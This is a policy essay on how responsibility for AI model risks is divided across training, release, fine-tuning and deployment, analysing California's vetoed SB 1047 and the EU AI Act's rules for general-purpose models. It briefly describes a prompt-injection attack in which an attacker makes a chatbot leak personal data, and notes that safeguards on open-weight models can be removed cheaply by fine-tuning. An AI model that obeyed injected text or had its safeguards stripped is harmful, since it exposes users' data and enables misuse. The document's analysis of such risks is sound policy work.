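# Who answers for the risks of an AI model, from training to deployment

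## The stages of a model's life and who controls each

One organisation usually trains an advanced AI model, and many others then adapt it, build products on it and use those products. The possible harms range from a chatbot leaking customers' personal data to a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Before anyone can settle the legal questions about a harm, they need to know which decisions led to it and who could have decided otherwise. Lawmakers have answered these questions differently. Some would place duties on the organisation that trains the model before training begins, while others wait until the model is released or someone is hurt.

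The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model or a product built on it, such as a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot. EU law calls the developer the "provider", a term that Reed, Austria and colleagues find unhelpful (*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). A model also differs from the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

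### From data to withdrawal

The stages below broadly follow the life cycle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. In practice, the stages overlap and developers repeat them.

The developer first selects the training data, collecting examples from across the internet and filtering out unwanted material. Researchers have shown that this filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Nobody involved later can choose this data, and few outsiders can see what was chosen, because companies usually disclose little about their training data.

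Then the developer starts pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer decides whether to start, how large to make the model, and how much data to use. The risk is that the finished model has abilities nobody planned for. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from UC Berkeley, advises developers to revisit their risk assessment before each new frontier training run, scale up in steps, and test the model after each step.

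In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves. It trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards some outputs and penalises others, and tests the model between rounds until it is satisfied with the results. Benchmarks can miss side effects of this training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models did.

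The developer can now use the model inside the company, whether or not it later releases it. Only the developer makes this decision, and often no one else knows about it. Leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Barrett and colleagues apply their guidance to unreleased models too, because anyone with access to a model can misuse it, including employees.

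At release, the developer chooses how much control to keep. It can hold the model's weights (its numerical parameters) on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. Open weights bring benefits, especially to researchers and smaller firms. But the developer cannot recall them, and users can run the model unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. A leak of the weights has much the same effect, so the developer's control also depends on its security.

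People other than the original developer, known as downstream modifiers, may also make decisions about a model by training it further on a smaller set of data. This process, called fine-tuning, can take few resources. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. Fine-tuned versions often have capabilities that the base model lacks, and the original developer may never have tested for them.

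The deployer decides what the product is for, which data and tools the model can reach, and how closely people check its work. A chatbot that only gives out opening hours can do little damage, but the same model could leak a customer database if given access to it. Even a wrong answer can cost the deployer money. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, includes the case of an airline whose chatbot misstated its bereavement policy. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer $812.02.

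Monitoring and withdrawal come last. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off. A deployer can withdraw its own product. But if the weights are public, the developer cannot shut down what others have built with them. A hosted model can also be hard to withdraw once many products depend on it and repairing it would disrupt them all.

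### Why responsibility is hard to place

Control passes along this chain, but knowledge often does not, and no one involved knows everything about the model and its use. Developers know their model's limits and known failures, as Reed and colleagues put it, but not how people will use it. Deployers know how it will be used, but they are often smaller and less technically capable, and typically cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The people affected by the model may have had no part in developing or deploying it.

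Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not know that they created the risk. The risk may also arise only when one company's component is combined with another's, so that each looks fine on its own.

Responsibility was easier to assign for older AI systems built for a single task, because the same organisation often chose the data and trained the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that with general-purpose models, the developer's work is further removed from the eventual harm, with more specialised roles in between. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software providers have sometimes used contracts to shift risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users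 have no practical control over the risk.

### Three grounds for giving someone a duty

Most arguments about who should answer for a risk rest on control, knowledge, or the ability to prevent the harm easily. Each is weak alone. If control were enough, a developer would have to answer for uses it could not foresee. A deployer may know that a model invents facts and still be unable to retrain it. Either party may be the one who can prevent a harm more easily. A developer can protect every product built on a model by putting one safeguard inside it, while a deployer can sometimes remove a risk just by cutting off access to a database.

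In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 to 3, although the panel judged them and users the most vulnerable.

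These ratings cannot show that developers are able to prevent the harms, because they are opinions and the study's definition of responsibility included obligation. The reasoning behind the ratings is more persuasive. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures by deployers or users would come too late, or work on too small a scale, to stop the most severe harms. This is plausible for weapons and cyberattacks, but much less so for harms from a badly configured chatbot.

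Barrett and colleagues turn the three grounds into a working rule. An organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has, or could develop, enough information and capability to act constructively, or if it has substantially more of them than others in the chain.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model, and a company fine-tunes it on old case files to advise tenants facing eviction. Under the rule, the developer should test for dangerous capabilities, because it has the direct access to the model and its training data that this requires. It should also identify foreseeable misuses, take precautions against them, and tell the company about the model's limits. The company should work out what could go wrong for tenants in particular, ask the developer for any information it lacks, and report serious flaws back. Only the company has the case files, so it should also consider testing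 the fine-tuned version as a developer would.

Because the rule says "could develop", a developer cannot escape the duty to test by declining to hire testers. The rule also contains an "or", so two organisations can be responsible for the same task. CoSAI, by contrast, wants exactly one accountable party per component, so that nobody can blame somebody else after an incident. In its worked example, an attacker uses a prompt injection (text crafted to override a chatbot's instructions) to extract personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack, the cloud platform for keeping customers' systems apart, the application's builder for input checks and data access, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. This division is clear and would speed up repairs, but it fits less well where the danger comes from how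 components combine, since every party may have done a passable job on its own component.

The Berkeley rule has its own weakness. It is voluntary, and each organisation judges its own capability.

### The legal tools

Law can make such duties binding in several ways. Take a single risk, that a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen:

1. A *prescriptive rule* would say in advance what to do, for example that developers must filter certain research out of the training data.
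2. A *general standard* would require reasonable care, and leave a court or regulator to decide later whether skipping the filter was careless.
3. A *disclosure duty* would make the developer report whether it filtered the data and what its tests found.
4. A *licensing or blocking power* would let an authority refuse or halt the training run or the release.
5. *Liability* would make those responsible pay for harm after it had happened.

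Regulators can write a good prescriptive rule only if they already know which precaution works. A general standard does not require that knowledge, but developers cannot be sure in advance that they have complied. Disclosure helps regulators learn what they do not know, but does not by itself require anyone to make a model safer. The power to block a model gives an authority direct control, but its usefulness depends on how well the authority can judge the model.

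Regulators need the least foresight when they rely on liability, but victims then have to supply the most evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Strict liability removes part of the burden of proof because victims don't have to show carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how the EU has revised its Product Liability Directive so that companies that make faulty software or parts are strictly liable too.

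### What training compute measures

A law on frontier models also has to define which models it covers, and most such laws count *training compute*: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed, the number of operations that hardware performs per second.) A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore take about

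$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

That is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for reporting under a US executive order that has since been revoked.

Compute measures the effort put into training a model, and only indirectly its danger. Lawmakers use it because it is easy to quantify, tends to rise with capability, and can be estimated before training starts. But a fixed threshold works less well over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

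Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does in use, which grows when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP that, if allowed 10,000 times more computation in use, might perform like one trained with 10^27. A threshold on training compute would not catch this gain. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that training compute remains useful as a first screen but cannot be used to govern what happens after training. This seems right. Regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine, but somebody still has to test those models.

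### The Collingridge dilemma

Compute is appealing partly because it is one of the few things anyone can know about a model early on. Collingridge (1980) described the general difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Chesterman (2023) applies this to AI and concludes that the real question is when to regulate, rather than whether.

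Rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, but a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime. AI makes the timing harder because the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) propose that regulators constantly observe, learn and adjust. Regulators can only do this if they know what is happening, and during training and internal use the developer has most of the information.

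*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds the dilemma real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Control has worked well where a few technically competent organisations run the risky facilities, as in nuclear power, but it has been harder for diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Frontier AI resembles the first case during training, when only a handful of companies are involved and control is feasible, although little is known about the risks. It resembles the second after an open-weight release, when control is mostly lost even though knowledge accumulates quickly.

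A model that stays on its developer's servers is an easier case, since the developer can still change it after seeing how people use it. Barrett and colleagues recommend scaling up in steps, which helps earlier, during development. It can reveal a worrying ability partly formed in a smaller model, while it is still easy for the developer to stop.

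## California's SB 1047: duties that began before training

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given the developers of the largest AI models legal duties that began before training. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the bill mainly concerned the development process, while other state bills of the time dealt mostly with what AI systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. The state Senate passed an early version in May 2024. The Assembly passed a heavily amended version on August 28, the Senate agreed to it the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

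The bill never took effect, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. But it set duties for almost every stage of a model's lifecycle, and the debate over it raised the main arguments for and against doing so.

### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been exempt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that legislators added the cost test because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a compute figure alone would eventually have applied to small companies. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not the $100 million, which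 would only have risen with inflation.

Most of the duties concerned what the bill called *critical harm*:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
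- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

### What a developer had to do, and when

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to set out a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

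The bill set further duties that a developer had to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. These duties would have covered internal use, such as a company using an unreleased model to work on its own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or "materially enabling" critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it beyond those three purposes.

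Afterwards the developer had to review its safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor, and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included theft of the weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check their customers' identities.

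The bill thus combined a prescriptive rule that every developer must have a protocol with a general standard of reasonable care for its contents. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have pushed careless companies to match more careful rivals, but it would have done much less if the whole industry was careless, although under the bill none of these factors was conclusive.

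The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages and injunctions. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers, a common practice in software.

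SB 1047 limited penalties to cases where critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but it did not limit injunctions in that way. Brookings therefore overstates the limit when it says the Attorney General could sue only in those cases. Still, California courts grant an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, as *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* points out. Its author, Nathan Calvin, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill.

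### Who would have answered for a fine-tuned model

A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all the duties. Anyone who spent less would have had no duties as a developer. The original developer would have had to consider these smaller modifications, because its protocol had to address what others might do to the model, including removing its safeguards.

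Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the research lab Answer.AI, describes in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that other people had fine-tuned in about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The original model's answers dismissed the detention camps in Xinjiang as a lie, while the fine-tuned version's answers described them in detail. Howard thought it wrong to hold the first developer responsible for such a change. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the same complaint in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), comparing this liability to making carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers have modified.

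The final text partly met this objection. As Calvin explains, the original model had to have made a real difference, so its developer would not have been liable if the culprit could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

However, the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" left a gap. It included a fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for a few dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. Legislators can hardly have intended this, given that Brookings puts the cost of removing the safeguards from open models at less than $2.50. A court might have closed the gap, because harm that the original covered model had materially enabled still counted. But cheap fine-tuning was the most likely way to misuse an open-weight model, and the bill should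 have been clear about it.

### What the amendments removed

The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the development of large models. Developers would have had to certify to it, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might cause and how likely their protocols were to fall short.

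In a letter to Wiener in early August, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) objected that company officers would be swearing to guesses. The firm also expected lawyers to tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless to readers. This second objection is a good one. The fear of prison, which some opponents encouraged, was much less justified. Wiener replied, in a letter that Brookings quotes, that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and perjury in California means stating something you know to be false.

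The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, leaving ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. They also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had argued in July that the division's mandate was broad and vague and that it would have no experience of building frontier models. The amendments gave the division's main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would have updated the compute thresholds, issued safety guidance and regulated auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's rules.

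These changes got the attention, but two others probably mattered more. One limited the state's ability to sue before harm occurred. Under the earlier text, the state could have sought large penalties for an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted this removed because nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own protocols and hold them liable if a bad one contributed to a catastrophe. Brookings, which traces the limit to Anthropic's request, thought it significantly reduced the bill's protection. That seems right, since liability is a poor deterrent when the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

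The other change gave developers more time to specify their tests. They would originally have had to detail them before training. The final text still required a testing procedure by then, but let developers wait until before use or release to record the specific tests. Anthropic had pointed out that a training run can last months and that a company cannot describe every later test in advance. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its effects are hardest to predict.

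Legislators also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Courts have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries, though it is probably less strict than reasonable assurance.

### Regulating the model or its uses

Many opponents thought no amendment could save the bill because it regulated AI models rather than harmful applications of them. In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Ng wanted laws against particular harmful applications, such as a bill on non-consensual deepfake pornography that the US Senate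 had just passed.

Howard's version of the argument is more technical. A model's weights are a list of numbers, and they do nothing until someone builds a system that feeds them inputs and acts on the outputs. Because anyone with the weights can also easily change the model's behaviour, Howard concluded that a model is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, so developers who had to show that a model was safe before releasing it could never publish its weights. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), an earlier submission to the bill's authors, proposed regulating uses in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

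Howard still supported some regulation of developers, and proposed regulating deployed systems above a compute threshold, including systems that a company runs only for itself. Midha went much further in opposing developer liability and wanted "zero liability at the model layer".

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the US ecosystem* (2024) that no developer can predict every possible use of a model, and that liability for misuse would make developers defensive. Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, added that American technology regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, and that building a bioweapon is already a federal crime. Most of these critics also predicted that the bill would slow innovation.

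SB 1047 didn't make developers answer for every use of a model, though Li's argument would be strong against a law that did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill covered a few specific, severe harms and required reasonable safeguards against them, not complete prevention. He was mostly right, although the category of "other grave harms" left developers guessing. Anthropic had asked for that category to be removed, but it stayed in.

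The bill's supporters thought it would be too late to act after a harmful use. According to their explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, models trained in the next couple of years might be able to help create weapons of mass destruction, so developers should begin taking precautions when they train them. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio (2024) made a related point about open-weight models, citing one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms of service forbade this, but nobody could recall the model once it was released. Bengio also argued that companies should not evaluate themselves, which fits slightly awkwardly with the bill's reliance on developers' own risk assessments, even with auditors checking them.

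Anthropic's July letter has the best reply to Ng's motor analogy. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that whoever trains a model has a duty to investigate its potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

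### A model that can help design a pathogen

Suppose a new general-purpose model could guide a novice through the design of a dangerous pathogen.

If the law governed only uses, the novice would be committing a crime, as Andreessen Horowitz says. But the law would apply after the fact, to someone who was prepared to kill thousands of people and might not care about prison. A regulator would also struggle to know which application to watch, because the novice could question an ordinary chatbot and wouldn't need a hospital's diagnostic tool or a power company's control system.

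Howard's proposal works better here. A company that hosts a chatbot is deploying a system, so the law could require it to block such questions. Once the weights are public, though, the novice can run the model at home and is the only deployer the law could regulate.

SB 1047 would have required the developer to test the model before releasing it, and to hold it back if the risk remained unreasonable. Before release, nobody else can run the tests unless the developer gives them access. Part of the risk also depends on training, since only the developer can filter hazardous biology out of the data. The exception for publicly available information would not have excused the developer of a model that pieced together obscure virology papers, because, as Calvin notes, that work takes expertise an ordinary person lacks.

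The example favours putting duties on the developer, but it gives weaker support for imposing them before training. Howard is right that weights on a secure server harm nobody. The concerns at that stage are whether someone can steal the weights and what data goes into the model. The bill required security but had no specific rule on training data, and most of its protection against the pathogen would have come just before the model's first use or release.

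The example also shows a weakness in Anthropic's argument. Training a model to refuse does not help much if anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals within an hour. The developer of an open-weight model would have had to filter the training data or withhold the weights. Howard feared that the bill would block open releases. It might well have blocked the release of a model like this one, which is hard to see as a defect.

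The use-based argument is stronger for some other harms. If an employer uses a model to screen job applicants and it rejects people because of their race, the employer has the applications, sees the decisions and can stop using the product. The developer may have none of this information. Li complained, correctly, that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes, but rules on use suit those harms better. Ng's principle fails only when the harm is so severe that punishing the user afterwards is not enough, and the developer can do something beforehand that nobody else can.

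### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI opposed the bill because California would be doing the regulating, not because the bill regulated development. In a letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of making sure that frontier systems "are developed and deployed safely". It argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and companies elsewhere. It said states could deal with issues such as hiring bias and deepfakes. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). This was fair, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them but did not say what was wrong with the protocols.

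Anthropic had declined to support the July text. After amendments that adopted many but not all of its requests, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It considered the burden feasible for companies like itself. It thought the main benefit was that every large developer would need a protocol and have to be honest about it, since at the time nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. It still worried about injunctions issued before any harm had occurred and about how the state would regulate auditors. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, as they already do in aerospace.

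Both companies had interests at stake. Anthropic already had a policy much like the one the bill required, so complying would have been easier for it than for a competitor without one. That does not make its argument wrong. Although the company markets itself on safety, its account of how hard its own policy was to apply is evidence against detailed early rules.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. In his veto message, he wrote that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He also rejected the idea that the state has no role in matters that affect national security, and acknowledged that California might have to act alone if Congress does not act.

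Newsom objected to how the bill selected models for regulation. It used their size and cost, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The bill also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom wrote that a large model would face stringent standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

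The criticism about small models is more convincing. A specialised biology model might cost far less than $100 million to train and still help someone make a pathogen. Because the cost threshold was fixed, the state agency could not have brought that model under the law, even with strong evidence that it was dangerous.

Sorting by use would not have solved this problem, and it would have created another, because the chatbot in the pathogen example would look harmless by Newsom's criteria. It works in no high-risk environment, makes no critical decisions and needs no sensitive data. The complaint about basic functions also misreads the bill, which required developers to find out whether a model could materially enable a critical harm, not to meet a separate safety standard for summarising an email. A model used mostly for emails may still be able to enable such a harm.

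In both criticisms, Newsom demanded that rules follow the actual danger. For severe risks, that means testing what models can do, including some smaller models. He asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but much of that evidence has to come from tests that developers run, and SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to run such tests and keep the results.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts on frontier models. A year later, California passed SB 53, which Senator Wiener's office describes as turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments on safety testing and protocols into law.

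## The EU AI Act: duties from the start of training, and who takes them on when a model is modified

The European Union's AI Act imposes many of the same duties as SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and they bind any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer of a very large model may owe its first duty before training begins, and most of its duties last as long as people use the model. Unlike SB 1047, the Act also regulates the companies that build products on a model and the organisations that use those products, so its drafters had to decide how to divide responsibility between them and the developer.

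The EU AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models* and *AI systems*, which are products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses *systemic risk*, the developer has further duties on safety and security. The Act defines systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses this risk.

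Two later documents supply much of the detail. In *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the rules. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out practical steps for models with systemic risk in its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary. Following it is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, while a developer that does not follow it must show how its own measures satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information.

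The developer of a model above the compute threshold can argue that the model's abilities fall short of the frontier. The developer bears the burden of proof, must meet its duties while the Commission decides, and cannot rely on its safeguards to make the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power partly answers Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous models. But the rules cover only general-purpose models, so they don't reach his best example, a specialised model. For instance, they would not apply to a model that can only design proteins, however dangerous it was.

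### From the first estimate to release

Suppose an American company plans to train a model using 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission notes that companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so it expects them to estimate the total before they start. This company's estimate is six times the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training begins. It must report the estimate and explain how it calculated it.

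Besides pretraining, the company's estimate must include later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate its own private training data, including samples it throws away. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting, because later training could take the model over it. For example, a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of post-training.

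The exclusion for distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, seems too generous. The developer need not count the compute that went into the larger model, so the small model can have much of the larger model's ability and still stay under the threshold. The Commission would then have to notice and designate it.

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins when the large pretraining run starts and includes everything the company later does to the model, before or after release. The company therefore cannot avoid its duties by giving an updated version a new name. Article 55, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The company must also test the model, including by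 attacking it as a hostile user would, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The legal basis for these duties before release is weaker than the guidelines suggest. A model formally enters the systemic-risk class when it meets the threshold. If the company spread its compute evenly over a 90-day run, the model would meet the threshold on day 15, although its life cycle would have begun on day 1. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Some lawyers have raised this exemption in connection with the Commission's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI.

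For a company that intends to release its model, the Commission's reading is still the better one. A duty to give notice before the end of training would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and a company that never offered its model in Europe would probably have no duties under the Act.

The European Commission considers even an unreleased model to be on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used such a model to handle its European customers' complaints would therefore have to comply with the Act. One that used the model only to speed up its own research might not have to, although SB 1047 would have covered that use too.

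### What the developer assesses, and when

A company that signs the Code must first create a safety framework. Samwald and colleagues give it four weeks after notifying the Commission to complete the framework, and require it to finish at least two weeks before release. A new developer that estimated its compute just before training could therefore be six weeks into the run before it needed a framework, though the leading companies already have theirs.

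In the framework, the company sets trigger points for tests during development, such as a given amount of training compute or the end of a training stage. These tests can be fairly light and often automated. Before release, the company must fully assess the model for at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it gathers evidence about the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in the framework, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

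The company sets those limits itself. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticises safety frameworks for this. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on safety, a risk is tolerable if it is acceptable by the current values of society, whereas an AI developer measures its model against limits it chose itself. This is a fair criticism of the Code, because two companies could test equally dangerous models, choose different limits, and both follow the Code. The Commission receives the frameworks and can demand stronger measures, but this restrains a lax company only if the Commission has enough experts to recognise that the company is lax.

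By the time it releases a model, the company should also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company describes the model, its tests and its safeguards in the report, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report straight away.

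The company does not need permission to release the model, and Article 55 does not explicitly ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 did. The AI Office may therefore start reading the report on the day the public starts using the model. This is tolerable for a hosted model, but if the weights are public and officials find a problem in the second week, thousands of people will already have copies of the model. The AI Office encourages developers of systemic-risk models to talk to it informally during training, but the guidelines do not require this. Developers planning an open release have the most reason to do it.

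After release, the company monitors the model in use, keeps its documentation up to date, and repeats the assessment if something undermines the earlier one. For its most capable models, it updates the Model Report at least every six months. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
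- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Compared with SB 1047's 72-hour deadline, this scale is stricter for attacks on infrastructure and looser for everything else. The longer periods make some sense, because a developer may need time to find out whether its model contributed to a death.

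### What passes down the chain

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on this model, and a city government uses the tool to shortlist job applicants.

The model's developer must give the software firm information without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The firm can lodge a complaint with the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. A developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from supplying this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, this model does not qualify for the exemption.

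The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and the software firm is the tool's provider. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists the duties of the firm and the city. The firm must manage the tool's risks, document how it works, complete a formal assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, and design it so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. The city, as deployer, must follow the firm's instructions, put competent people in charge, and make sure that the data it enters are relevant. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and suspend use if the tool turns out to be dangerous.

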